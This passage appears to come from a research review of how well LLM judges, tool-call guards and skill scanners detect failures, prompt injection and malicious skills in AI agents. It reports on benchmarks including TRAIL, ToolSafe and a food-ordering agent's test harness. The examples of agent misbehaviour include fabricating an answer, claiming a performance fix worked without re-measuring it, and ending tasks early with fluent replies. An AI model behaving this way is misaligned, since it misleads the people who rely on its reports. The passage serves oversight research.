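At least four agents reported something about nearly every one of these changes, and the Defending Code harness later found six of the 22 that it completed, so these shared failures do not show that the evidence was missing. Yang and colleagues list several possible explanations, which their results cannot distinguish: the flaws may be unusually difficult, the reference answers may demand too much, the judge may make the same mistake for every agent, or the models may share gaps in their training data.

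The judge's standard strongly affects which findings count. In 68% of the eight agents' misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but the judge ruled that it was a different problem. One flaw in curl, a data transfer program, leaves a pointer to memory that the program has already freed. All eight agents commented on the right file, but four described the problem as a memory leak and the three GPT agents described it as a logic error.

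Two judges disagreed about one of the reports on this flaw. The report, from GLM 5.3, correctly identified that the pointer referred to memory owned by the connection but classified the flaw as a leak and only a potential hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited the report, but Claude Opus 5.5 and the researchers who checked the case by hand rejected it. The two judges gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Evaluators that diagnose agents' own errors, covered in the next section, also have to distinguish between similar kinds of defect.

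Strict judging probably doesn't explain the zero in CR-Bench, because its judge accepts any comment that "identifies or relates to the same issue". An agent that noticed a memory problem but misdescribed it would have had a reasonable chance of getting credit.

### A weakness that the bug classes do not show

Flaws can also be grouped by the number of files a reviewer has to understand to explain them. Yang and colleagues marked these files for each flaw and called them root-cause files. The pooled recall of the eight agents was 69.6% for flaws with one root-cause file and 38.5% for flaws with five or more. The table of recall by class does not show this difference, which is an example of the hidden stratification that the previous section described for medical images.

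Yang and colleagues do not say how many flaws are in the group with five or more files, but the number must be between 8 and 52. Eight of these flaws lie outside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and V8 has 44 flaws in total.

Recall was lower for flaws that span many files even among changes of similar size, so the large changes in which these flaws tend to occur don't seem to explain the whole difference. In changes to six or more files, recall was 59.0% for flaws with one root-cause file and 38.6% for those with five or more. Part of this gap may come from V8, where the agents had their lowest average recall, 45.2%. Without V8, recall was 70.3% and 51.6%, though the second figure is based on only eight flaws.

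The agents had access to all the relevant files, but an agent with search tools chooses what to read and may not open every file it needs. The agent opened none of the root-cause files in only 1.5% of the misses. It may still have read too little in the other misses, because that figure excludes cases where the agent opened, for example, one of five root-cause files. Counting the root-cause files opened in each miss would help distinguish a failure to find the evidence from a failure to understand it.

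### Differences between classes and between datasets

A guard is a classifier that checks a tool call before the agent carries it out. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on tool calls from three existing sets of agent tasks. In AgentHarm, the unsafe calls come from harmful user requests. In Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo, they come from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent processes. Annotators labelled each call safe, controversial or unsafe, and the main results count controversial calls as unsafe.

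GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, had a recall of 96.2% on AgentHarm but 60.1% on ASB. Mou and colleagues attribute the drop to prompt injection, but GPT-4o's recall was 100% on AgentDojo, where the unsafe calls also come from prompt injection. The table below adds the false alarms, which can be calculated from the accuracy and the size of each set.

| Set | Source of unsafe calls | Unsafe calls caught | Recall | Safe calls flagged | False-alarm rate |
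|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | User's request | 505 of 525 | 96.2% | 161 of 206 | 78.2% |
| ASB | Prompt injection | 1,525 of 2,537 | 60.1% | 777 of 2,700 | 28.8% |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 352 of 352 | 100% | 540 of 868 | 62.2% |

GPT-4o flagged most of the safe calls in AgentHarm and AgentDojo, so its high recall there is partly a result of flagging most calls, safe or unsafe. Its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by 18 points on AgentHarm, 31 on ASB and 38 on AgentDojo. By this measure, GPT-4o was worst at separating unsafe calls from safe ones on AgentHarm, where its recall was 96.2%.

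The two injection sets differ in other ways that could explain the gap between 96.2% and 60.1%. About half of the attack tools in ASB have openly malicious names and descriptions, whereas the injected tasks in AgentDojo misuse ordinary tools such as email. Mou and colleagues also wrote separate labelling rules for each set. The results for GPT-4o therefore show a difference between datasets, but they do not show that prompt injection caused it.

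The evidence for a difference between classes is stronger for some guards. Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 81.3% on AgentHarm, but 15.5% on ASB and 21.9% on AgentDojo, the two injection datasets. Qwen3Guard's recall on the same three datasets was 85.0%, 7.6% and 1.7%. Their developers built both guards to moderate prompts and responses, and in AgentDojo the user's own request is harmless. Two datasets are few, but a weakness that appears in both is less likely to come from the quirks of one.

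Qwen3Guard also caught none of the 352 unsafe calls in AgentDojo when Mou and colleagues counted controversial calls as safe. Its accuracy was still 71.2%, which equals the share of safe calls in the set, so it must have passed every call. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, caught 97.2% of the same unsafe calls, but its many false alarms lowered its accuracy to 60.9%. Qwen3Guard's zero was therefore due to the guard itself rather than a lack of evidence in the calls.

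Qwen3Guard's zero also depends on the rule that converts ratings into verdicts. Under the stricter rule, which counts a rating of "controversial" as a detection, it caught 6 of the 352 unsafe AgentDojo calls. The rule made a much larger difference for TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained themselves. TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls under the stricter rule but only 52.8% under the looser one, because it had rated 129 of them, more than a third, as only controversial.

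### Scanners for malicious skills

Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts and other files, that users install to give an agent a new ability. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They tested three existing scanners and several simple text classifiers. For the hardest test, they trained the classifiers without three of the collections, then used those three as a test set of 839 malicious and 545 benign skills.

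| Detector | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, static mode | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cisco scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |

SkillSpector detected none of the 839 malicious skills and flagged three benign ones. Wang and colleagues had switched off the part of the scanner that uses a language model. They also gave every detector only the main instruction text, without the skill's scripts or a record of the skill in use. A skill counted as detected only if SkillSpector's own rule would have blocked it. The result is valid for this configuration, but it does not show how the complete scanner would perform on complete packages.

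SkillFortify had a recall of 25.3%, but it flagged benign skills at about twice the rate of malicious ones. On this test set, a skill it flagged was therefore less likely to be malicious than one it didn't flag. A low recall is evidence of partial ability only if the false-alarm rate is even lower.

The word-based classifier received the same text as SkillSpector and detected 95.6% of the malicious skills. This does not prove that the text contained enough evidence, because the classifier may have partly recognised differences in how the collections were written. At least 720 of the 839 malicious skills came from SkillHarm, which contributed no benign skills, while 455 of the 545 benign ones came from another collection. When Wang and colleagues split skills from all collections at random between training and test, the classifier flagged 9.4% of benign skills. On the collections it had not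 seen in training, it flagged 62.4%, so its recall on the benign class fell from 90.6% to 37.6%.

The same problem affects comparisons between threat classes. Wang and colleagues could assign 4,983 of the malicious skills to one or more of 11 classes, using labels from the original collections. One collection supplied 2,755 of the 3,320 skills that execute or deliver harmful code. Another, MalSkillBench, supplied 262 of the 330 that abuse computing resources or disrupt availability. If a scanner did badly on this second class, the cause could be the threat itself or how MalSkillBench's developers collected and built their examples. Testers can separate these causes by comparing recall on the same class across collections, and on different classes within one collection, where each has enough cases.

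## Kinds of defect in agents and how well automated evaluators recognise them

An evaluator that diagnoses an agent's errors has to identify the kind of each error, which is harder than noticing that something went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test this. Human annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces and recorded the class, location and severity of each. Only four traces contain no error, so a judge that called every trace faulty would be right 97% of the time without identifying the class of any error.

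### Three groups of errors

The TRAIL taxonomy has 20 classes in three groups, plus a remainder class for errors specific to a task's domain.

Reasoning errors include hallucinations, poor retrieval, misread tool outputs, wrong tool choices, badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which the agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video. The agent never found them and fabricated its final answer, "1325, 1250".

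System execution errors arise in the software around the model. Examples include a misleading tool description, a missing API key, a timeout, and a server rejecting a request. In one trace, the model's provider rejected a call because the agent had exceeded its rate limit.

Planning and coordination errors concern the whole run. This group covers lost context, excessive repetition of tool calls ("resource abuse" in Deshpande and colleagues' terms), deviation from the goal and poor coordination of subtasks. In one trace, a coding agent printed the entire output of a tool that reads code repositories, although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters. The annotators labelled this error "context handling failure", but "instruction non-compliance" would have fitted as well.

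### What TRAIL and MAST leave out

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, an earlier taxonomy for systems in which several agents work together. MAST sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faulty specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and missing or incorrect verification.

Some of MAST's 14 failure modes are close to a TRAIL class. For instance, step repetition resembles resource abuse, and loss of conversation history resembles a context handling failure. In other cases, the same behaviour has different names in the two taxonomies. In one TRAIL trace, an agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the task. TRAIL's annotators labelled this a tool selection error, whereas in MAST it would be a mismatch between reasoning and action.

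MAST has no classes for failures of the surrounding software, so an evaluator based on it would have no suitable label for a run that broke because of an expired API key. TRAIL has eight classes for such failures but none for missing verification. It also has no separate class for an agent that withholds information from another agent or ignores what another agent reports; the closest is the broad class of task orchestration. Because each TRAIL task starts from a single request, the traces are a poor source of examples of defects that develop over several turns with a customer, which the next section covers.

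Neither taxonomy has a class for unsafe behaviour, although TRAIL's annotators gave each trace a security score from 1 to 5. *AgentCompass* (Kartik, Sapra and colleagues, 2025) extends TRAIL's taxonomy with a group for safety and security risks, such as leaked personal data, and another for "reflection gaps", such as an agent's failure to correct itself after an error.

To test their system on TRAIL, Kartik and colleagues had to map the system's labels to TRAIL's classes. They mapped both "hallucinated content" and "hallucinated tool result" to language-only hallucinations, even though TRAIL has a separate class for invented tool outputs. If the system correctly identified an invented tool result, it would therefore be scored as having missed an error in that separate class.

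### The traces and their labels

Of the traces, 117 record a research system in which a manager agent directs a search agent through GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches. Both agents use OpenAI's o3-mini. The other 31 record a single coding agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trying to fix real bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The coding traces average more than 600,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

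Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance account for 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%, while system execution errors are rare. These shares do not estimate how often a deployed agent makes each kind of error, because Deshpande and colleagues added constraints such as output limits for the coding traces to provoke errors, which gave the agent more instructions to break.

The common errors are often minor. Annotators rated about 44% of the formatting and instruction errors as low impact. Deshpande and colleagues warn that API failures, though infrequent, can be catastrophic because agents often cannot recover from them.

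Four annotators with experience of software engineering and debugging spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace in TRAIL. Each trace is made up of spans, which are recorded steps such as a model call or a tool call. Reviewers later checked 63 traces and changed 5.6% of the spans in the coding traces and 5.3% in the research traces. Only 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans contain an error, so the share of error labels that needed correction could be considerably higher than these percentages.

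Madvil and colleagues found several faults that remain in the labels:

- In one trace, the agent called a scrolling tool with the same kind of malformed arguments at four steps in a row. The annotators placed the error on the tool call at two steps and on the model call at the other two.
- In another trace, the annotators marked two web searches as resource abuse and claimed that the agent had repeated a call with an empty query. Both queries contained search terms. The agent had simplified the second one because an error message advised it to, and the search succeeded.
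- One step carries both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" for the same behaviour, in which the agent skipped a planned search and answered without it.

Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which tested its own product against these labels, so they have an interest in finding faults in them. But TRAIL is public and they identify the traces, so others can check the examples. Even an evaluator that diagnosed every error correctly would score below 1 against faulty labels. It would also lose location points on the repeated scrolling error, because TRAIL's prompt requires judges to mark only the first instance of most errors.

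### What the support-weighted F1 rewards

TRAIL's main measure of how well a judge recognises error classes is a weighted F1. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* how the official scoring program calculates it. For each class, the program compares the traces in which the judge reported that class with those in which the annotators did. The error's location within the trace doesn't matter, and ten formatting errors in one trace count the same as one. The program calculates an F1 for each class from this comparison and weights it by the number of traces that contain the class.

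Like any support-weighted average, this measure depends mainly on performance on the common classes. If the weights followed the number of errors, a judge could score 0.42 with perfect scores on formatting and instruction errors and zero on everything else. The exact figure would differ because the weights follow the number of traces instead. No model in the 2025 tests scored above 0.389 on the research traces.

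Common classes are also the easiest to score well on by guessing. If formatting errors occurred in 60% of the traces, a judge that reported one in every trace without reading any would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 0.75. For a class that occurs in 3 of the 148 traces, the same strategy would give an F1 of only 0.04. In 2025, Deshpande and colleagues cited a best score of 0.57 for formatting errors. A constant guess would match that score if 40% of the traces had formatting errors.

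### Results by class in 2025

Deshpande and colleagues gave each trace to eight models as a single input and asked them to list its errors. The table shows F1 for some of the hardest classes and for two on which the models' scores differed widely.

| Class | Lower scores | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Context handling failures | 0.00 (seven models) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.18 |
| Tool selection errors | 0.00–0.08 (five models) | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.26, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.27, o3 0.53 |
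| Task orchestration | 0.00–0.08 (seven models) | Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.47 |
| Poor information retrieval | Below 0.30 (six models) | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.50, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.53 |
| Goal deviation | 0.05 or less (four models) | o3 0.24, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.31, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.41, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.70 |

Trace length explains only part of the failure to recognise context-handling errors. Deshpande and colleagues designed the coding traces partly to elicit this kind of error, and the traces exceeded the input limits of o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models also scored 0.00, even though they accept about a million tokens and produced results on the coding traces.

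Two models with similar overall scores can have very different weaknesses. On the research traces, o3 had a weighted F1 of 0.296 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.337. Of the eight models, o3 was the best at recognising tool selection errors and Flash was the best at recognising task orchestration errors, but each scored 0.08 or less in the category where the other was best. A team that chose Flash for its higher overall score would have had almost no ability to detect wrong tool choices.

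### The re-evaluation of May 2026

Madvil and colleagues tested a system that splits the evaluation into separate assessments instead of giving a judge the whole trace at once. GPT-5.4 assesses each model call and tool call separately, for example on whether it followed instructions and whether its reasoning was sound. It also checks the whole run for problems such as redundant tool calls and departures from the plan. A language model then translates the failed assessments into TRAIL's classes.

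The trace with the invented airflow figures shows why the system assesses both the whole run and single steps. The whole-run assessment found the poor retrieval and the repeated failed calls, which the single-step assessment missed. Only the single-step assessment found the malformed tool arguments, and both found the invented answer.

The system scored 0.58 on context handling failures, where the best score in 2025 was 0.18. It scored 0.68 on instruction non-compliance and 0.67 on both formatting errors and resource abuse. Its score on task orchestration was 0.40, below the 0.47 that Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved a year earlier. It had the highest score in seven classes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, still led in five.

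Some of the single-pass judges had perfect scores on faulty tool definitions, resource exhaustion and timeouts. Madvil and colleagues attribute these scores to the very small number of traces containing each defect. If only one trace contains a defect, a judge scores 1.00 for finding it without raising a false alarm and 0.00 for missing it.

Madvil and colleagues left AgentCompass out of the class-by-class comparison because its paper does not report F1 for individual classes. AgentCompass had a weighted F1 of 0.309 on the research traces and 0.232 on the coding traces. A system with these averages could recognise half of all context handling failures, or none of them.

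### Newer results

In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues published TRAIL results for a system called Sauron. Sauron turns each class into a statement, such as "the trace contains no formatting error", and searches the trace for evidence. A separate step checks each piece of evidence against its source before Sauron can use it in a verdict. The table compares Sauron's weighted F1 with earlier results. "Single pass" means a model read the whole trace at once.

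| Evaluator | Published | Research traces | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single pass | 2025 | 0.389 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single pass | 2025 | 0.337 | 0.213 |
| AgentCompass | 2025 | 0.309 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4, single pass | May 2026 | 0.434 | 0.504 |
| Deepchecks system with GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 0.547 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, single pass | October 2026 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
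| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The Deepchecks system and Sauron have almost the same scores, despite their different designs and models. Faults in TRAIL's labels may be lowering both scores, but the table cannot show by how much.

For recognising classes, the results of Madvil and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the bottleneck is the method of evaluation rather than the capability of the model. On the coding traces, the best single-pass score rose from 0.213 in 2025 to 0.504 with GPT-5.4, and the Deepchecks system scored 0.698, so about 60% of the total gain came with the newer model. On the research traces, less than a third did. The scores for GPT-5.4 alone also leave out the traces that were too long for it, 6% of the research traces and 23% of the coding traces.

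The evidence for their conclusion is stronger for locating errors. On the research traces, GPT-5.4 had a location accuracy of 0.292 in a single pass and 0.823 within the Deepchecks system. But the two groups define "location accuracy" differently. Madvil and colleagues define it as the share of flagged spans that the annotators had also marked, which is precision. Sanayei and colleagues define it as the share of marked spans that the evaluator found, which is recall. A judge that flagged every span in TRAIL would have a precision of 29% and a recall of 100%. If both groups calculated the metric as they define it, the Deepchecks system's 0.823 cannot be compared with Sauron's 0.73.

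### Errors that the trace does not show

TRAIL's annotators did not check information outside the traces, so we can learn little from its scores about errors that are visible only in a database or a running program. Sanayei and colleagues tested some of these errors separately. They edited recorded runs of a personal assistant to insert 13 kinds of fault, with 49 examples of each, and paired every faulty run with a clean one. A judge's score for each kind of fault is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, and its overall score is the mean of these 13 scores.

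Autorubric, an LLM judge, scored 0.71 overall when it received the full trace. It scored −0.94 on state mismatches, in which a stored value differs from the one the agent reported, and −0.20 on silent write failures, in which a tool reported a value that is missing from storage. It averaged about 0.94 on the other 11 kinds of fault.

Autorubric's score of −0.94 is far below the score of about zero that random guessing would produce. This may be mostly because it refused to answer, rather than because it gave wrong verdicts. Autorubric has no tools for inspecting stored data, and the scoring rules count a refusal as an error on both faulty and clean runs, so a judge that never answered would score −1. Refusals would be a much less serious fault than wrong verdicts, because they can alert a team to missing evidence.

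Archipelago, a judge that compares the stored data before and after a run but does not see the trace, showed the opposite pattern. Its overall score was only 0.08, but it scored 0.55 on state mismatches and 1.00 on silent write failures. A team that chose between the two judges by overall score would reject the one that found every silent write failure. Sauron, which can inspect both the trace and the stored data, scored 0.90 on state mismatches and 1.00 on silent write failures. Access to the trace is also of limited use if the harness silently replaces wrong tool outputs, as the section on harness defects describes.

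Some agents stop before the task is finished and send a fluent, polite reply. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies such silent failures in customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Of 660 runs, 596 failed. An LLM judge based on the open model Mistral-24B called 99% of the runs failures, so its recall was about 99% and its accuracy about 90%.

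Naagarajan and Streif tested whether the judge could tell failed runs from successful ones by ranking them by the probability of failure it assigned. The AUC was 0.433 (95% interval 0.358 to 0.501), no better than chance. Ranking the runs by their number of steps gave an AUC of 0.716. Success depended on the final state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off to human staff as a failed one.

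This was one mid-sized model with one prompt, and a stronger judge might do better. Naagarajan and Streif also cite Advani (2026), who tested five judges with five prompting strategies on a related benchmark and found no combination that exceeded 0.65. Naagarajan and Streif had more success with a detector that measures how far the agent's internal activations, the numbers its model computes at each step, lie from their usual values in successful runs. Its AUC was 0.787, but fell to 0.624 for failures in which no tool had returned an error.

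### Defects in software that an agent writes

Every edit in a coding agent's trace may look plausible even when the resulting program is faulty. *When Agents Implement Systems* (Madduru, 2026) describes five defects that Claude introduced while building a data system from a detailed specification.

| Defect | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The program's search for its settings depended on the folder from which it started | It crashed when started in one particular way |
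| The program stored items under random identifiers, so repeating an operation did not give the same result | A test that repeated the operation, which the agent's original tests had not done |
| A query returned links between items but left out some of the linked items | The software that draws the links crashed |
| The program made its network calls one after another | The user noticed the delay |
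| Labels grew until they filled the screen | An automated comparison of screenshots |

People found all five only when they ran the software. A careful reviewer might have spotted the random identifiers in the code, but the label defect was harder to see. The program set the size of a label to b/s, where b is the intended size on screen and s is the zoom factor, so that the label would stay the same size on screen as the user zoomed in. It also set a minimum size c. Once s exceeded b/c, the program used c instead, so the label's size on screen became c × s and grew with further zooming. The code contained no type error, and no existing test failed.

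The existing tests also failed to detect the missing items, because they checked the links but not whether both ends were present. The agent later made the same mistake in a second part of the program before it added a test for the rule itself. Madduru studied one agent in one session, so the five cases cannot show how common such defects are.

The agent's report on the slow network calls was unreliable too. One document had taken 242 seconds to process. The agent changed the program to make several calls at once, tried it on a smaller document and reported that the fix worked. It never timed the original document again. A judge that read this trace would find a reasonable change, a test and a good result, but no evidence that the program processed the original document any faster.

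## A production judge that noticed defects and reported none

An evaluator can notice a defect that is never counted in the reported failure rate. Over 220 test conversations with the food-ordering agent from the first section, the LLM judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, but the gate reported no failures. *Catching One in Five*, by Zhang and colleagues, traces what happened to those notes.

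The paper is a preprint in which a company, Lumivate, studies its own product, so the company controlled the conversations, the labels and the analysis. The results are unflattering to the product, which makes exaggeration less likely. But they also support the case for a remedy, since Zhang and colleagues cite one of them as motivation for their slice-based test suite in a companion paper.

### The judge, the gate and the reviewers

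The harness generated the conversations from 34 kinds of scenario, so they are not a sample of real orders. Each conversation, which Zhang and colleagues call a round, is in English, Mandarin or a mixture of the two.

The judge scores each round on intent, brand voice and personalisation. When it fails a round on any of these, the harness records the case in a ledger, and a case that recurs becomes a permanent test. The gate responds only to crashes, missing replies and failed hard-coded checks, not to the judge's scores or notes.

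The headline figures for "judge recall" measure this gate, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Even a judge that diagnosed every defect would not have changed the gate's verdicts. The figures therefore show what the company's release check could detect, but they are poor evidence of how well language models can judge conversations.

An analyst read the full conversations and tool calls to find what the gate missed, and recorded a behaviour as a pattern only if it recurred across several rounds, scenarios or languages. This rule leaves out one-off defects, so the number of patterns understates how much went wrong.

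Zhang and colleagues used a stricter procedure for the largest batch. One reviewer per kind of scenario listed suspected issues, and a verifier then tried to refute each one. Of 147 suspected issues, the verifier confirmed 85 and explicitly refuted 22. Zhang and colleagues describe this review as "human-in-the-loop" and the verifier as "prompted", so language models may have done part of the work.

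### Two of nine, and none of 100

The three batches of reviewed rounds gave the following results:

| Rounds | Confirmed by reviewers | Captured automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 patterns | 2 of the 9 patterns |
| 166–265 | 23 defects and 7 further patterns | No round flagged |
| 1–160, after fixes | 85 issues and 14 further patterns | No recall figure |

Recall was 22% of patterns in the first batch and 0% of individual defects in the second. One pattern can cover many defects, so the two figures cannot be averaged or read as a decline. Zhang and colleagues also quote a pooled estimate of about 18% but don't give the counts behind it.

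The first two results are also hard to reconcile, because rounds 166–196 lie within rounds 166–265. If the numbers refer to the same conversations, a gate that flagged none of the 100 rounds cannot have captured two patterns in the first 31. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the overlap.

The company may have run these rounds again after changing the agent. The round numbers do not seem to be chronological, since the batch numbered 1–160 came after fixes to problems found in the other two batches.

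Alternatively, the two results may describe different evaluators. The paper's results section attributes the two captured patterns to the gate, but its abstract attributes them to the judge, and its method section counts what "the judge's pipeline captured". If the two patterns were entries in the judge's ledger, both results could hold for the same conversations, because the judge could have failed some rounds on an axis while the gate passed them all. This reading fits the rest of the paper better, but it would mean that 22% and 0% do not measure the same recall.

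The zero is the more secure result, because the gate's code explains it and two other sets of rounds are consistent with it. In the 220 rounds with 125 notes, the gate again reported no failures. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, it reported 121 failures, all because the agent had returned no response. The judge wrote a note on 144 of the rounds in which the agent did respond, and the gate passed every one. The gate's failure rate fell from 32% in the earlier set to 0% in the later one, which shows that the agent had stopped hanging but not whether it handled orders correctly.

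*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap between execution checks and quality checks. The components of its evaluation system flagged 55 of 107 sessions in total, but the execution check flagged only 6. On its own, it would have missed the other 49, or 89% of the flagged sessions. Some of those 49 may have been sound, since an automatic flag is weaker evidence of a defect than a reviewer's confirmation.

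### How order failures became "brand voice"

Zhang and colleagues used a keyword search to sort the judge's notes from the 220 rounds by subject, and compared each note's subject with the axis under which the judge had scored the problem.

| Subject of the note | Notes | Scored under brand voice |
|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and other guardrails | 105 | 104 |
| Contents of the cart and other state | 9 | 9 |
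| Tone | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 125 | 121 |

The confirmation rule forbids the agent to place an order until the customer has explicitly confirmed it. An agent can break the rule by ordering too early, or make the opposite mistake and ignore a clear confirmation. The judge scored 113 of the 114 notes on confirmation and cart defects under brand voice, although neither failure is about tone. The ledger also leans towards brand voice, with 43 of its 74 entries, compared with 28 for intent and 3 for personalisation. A team that sorted its work by axis could easily spend time on the agent's wording when the fault was in how it placed orders.

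None of the 125 notes became a gate failure. This count comes directly from the logs, so it does not depend on human labels or on how anyone sorted the notes.

The figure of 113 out of 114 is less certain. Zhang and colleagues argue that sorting errors hardly matter because nearly all notes fall under brand voice whatever their subject. This supports the proportion, but not the claim that the judge misfiled the notes. The word "confirm" can appear in almost any complaint about an ordering conversation, so the keyword search may have counted notes about the tone of a confirmation message as confirmation defects. Brand voice would be the right axis for those notes. Reading a sample would show how often this happened.

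### Defects without an axis

The judge had few ways to report the defects it noticed under this rubric. Reviewers confirmed 30 patterns across the three batches, and the rubric has no axis for half of them.

| Kind of pattern | Patterns | Matching axis |
|---|---|---|
| State-tracking, such as the cart, quantities and what "it" refers to | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and tools | 8 | Intent, in part |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
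| Guardrails, such as order confirmation and budgets | 3 | None |
| Recovery, such as resuming after an escalation | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies how to construct rubrics for legal work, describes the general problem: "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". The ordering agent's judge could still describe a defect its rubric didn't cover in a note. But the missing criterion had no score, so no count or average could show how often the agent violated it.

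A missing rubric axis resembles an uncovered class, but these scenarios did produce the defects, and human reviewers found them in the conversations. More test cases would not have helped, because the rubric had nowhere to record the defects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure is "one of routing, not perception". Their data support this for order confirmation, the subject of 105 notes, but much less for state-tracking. Among the categories without an axis, state-tracking has the most patterns, yet it has only 9 notes. The comparison is rough because the patterns are kinds of defect found in other batches, while each note concerns one round. Still, it suggests that the judge may often have failed to notice a wrong cart.

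Zhang and colleagues propose adding axes for state-tracking, guardrails, recovery and safety, and letting a failure on any of them fail the gate. They predict that the new axes alone would correct the labels of guardrail failures but would detect few of the defects that depend on several turns. They have not yet tested this. They suggest judging a batch of human-labelled rounds again with the longer rubric and counting how many more defects the judge reports.

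### Defects that span several turns

In the allergy scenario from the first section, the customer mentions the dairy allergy and adds "go ahead and confirm anyway". The agent might reply politely that it has placed the order. That reply is fine if the cart holds a black coffee, but if it holds a latte with ordinary milk, the agent has sold dairy to an allergic customer without a warning.

The last exchange is identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to combine the allergy with the contents of the cart, which the agent established in earlier turns, and check whether the agent raised the conflict before placing the order. The word "anyway" is not enough to distinguish the cases, since the customer may not know which items contain milk.

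Another scenario has no safety risk but depends on a longer conversation. The customer asks for the total for a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally says "just confirm my order". That order is the one the agent proposed three turns earlier. An agent that has lost track of the proposal, or has since changed the price, can still produce a fluent confirmation.

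Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge catches fewer of the defects that take more context to recognise. They rate its ability as "medium" for an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, "low" for items wrongly added to the cart, and close to none for a lost proposal. They give no counts, so the ratings are better read as their impression than as a measured trend. The "very low" rating for order confirmation, which they class among the defects needing several turns, also seems inconsistent with the 105 notes on it. Presumably the rating describes what the judge reported rather than what it noticed.

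It is also unclear how much of each conversation the judge received. Zhang and colleagues first describe it as scoring the transcript, but later attribute its failures to scoring only the last turn. If it received the whole transcript, the judge or its rubric failed to use the available evidence. No judge could have reliably recognised the allergy problem from the last turn alone.

Withholding evidence from a judge can have a large effect on its verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied the information given to three judges while keeping the models and prompts the same. In one example, an assistant told a user that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it pointed to a passage that gave a price per square foot.

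On a benchmark for checking claims against documents, the three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source did better than the best one without it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho. They tested judges on answers and summaries, not on agents that fill a cart. But a judge that can't see the cart is limited in the same way as one that can't see the source, because an acceptable reply and a defective one can look identical.

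A judge may not need the whole record. In the same study, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall, while placing the source among ten irrelevant documents led to a loss of 2 to 5 points. For the ordering agent, the relevant part might be the cart before and after each turn, any allergies the customer has mentioned and the current proposal. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge this information, or letting it call the same cart tool as the agent.

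Judging whole conversations also requires a definition of success. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) defines success by whether the agent completed every valid task and, if it did not, records what prevented it. It assigns each conversation one of seven end states, which separate model failures from gaps in the information the business supplied. Invalid and unfinished conversations have their own states, so a customer leaving halfway does not automatically count as an agent failure.

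Checking only for completion would still miss the allergy defect, since the agent placed the order the customer asked for. An evaluator would also need the business's rule on allergens. The framework allows for this by requiring judges to check an agent's conduct against the business's operating procedures.

### Were the notes accurate?

Nobody has measured how often the judge's notes were right. This matters for the proposed remedy, because a gate that failed every round with a note would have failed 57% of the 220 rounds.

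The 57% is the share of all rounds that have a note, so it does not establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that the judge makes "the right observation on a majority of defective rounds". To support that claim, they would need to know which rounds were defective and how many of those had an accurate note.

Zhang and colleagues have labels that could help. Two annotators independently reviewed 80 rounds without seeing the judge's scores or notes. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9, and both found defects in 8 of the same rounds. They agreed on 90% of rounds overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. The researchers use these labels to test the reliability of human review but do not compare them with the judge's notes.

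A rough estimate puts the precision of the judge's notes at about 35% at best. At least one annotator found a defect in 16 of the 80 rounds (20%). If the judge wrote notes on 57% of these rounds too, it wrote about 45. Even if those notes covered all 16 rounds with a defect, the other 29 or so would concern rounds in which neither annotator saw one.

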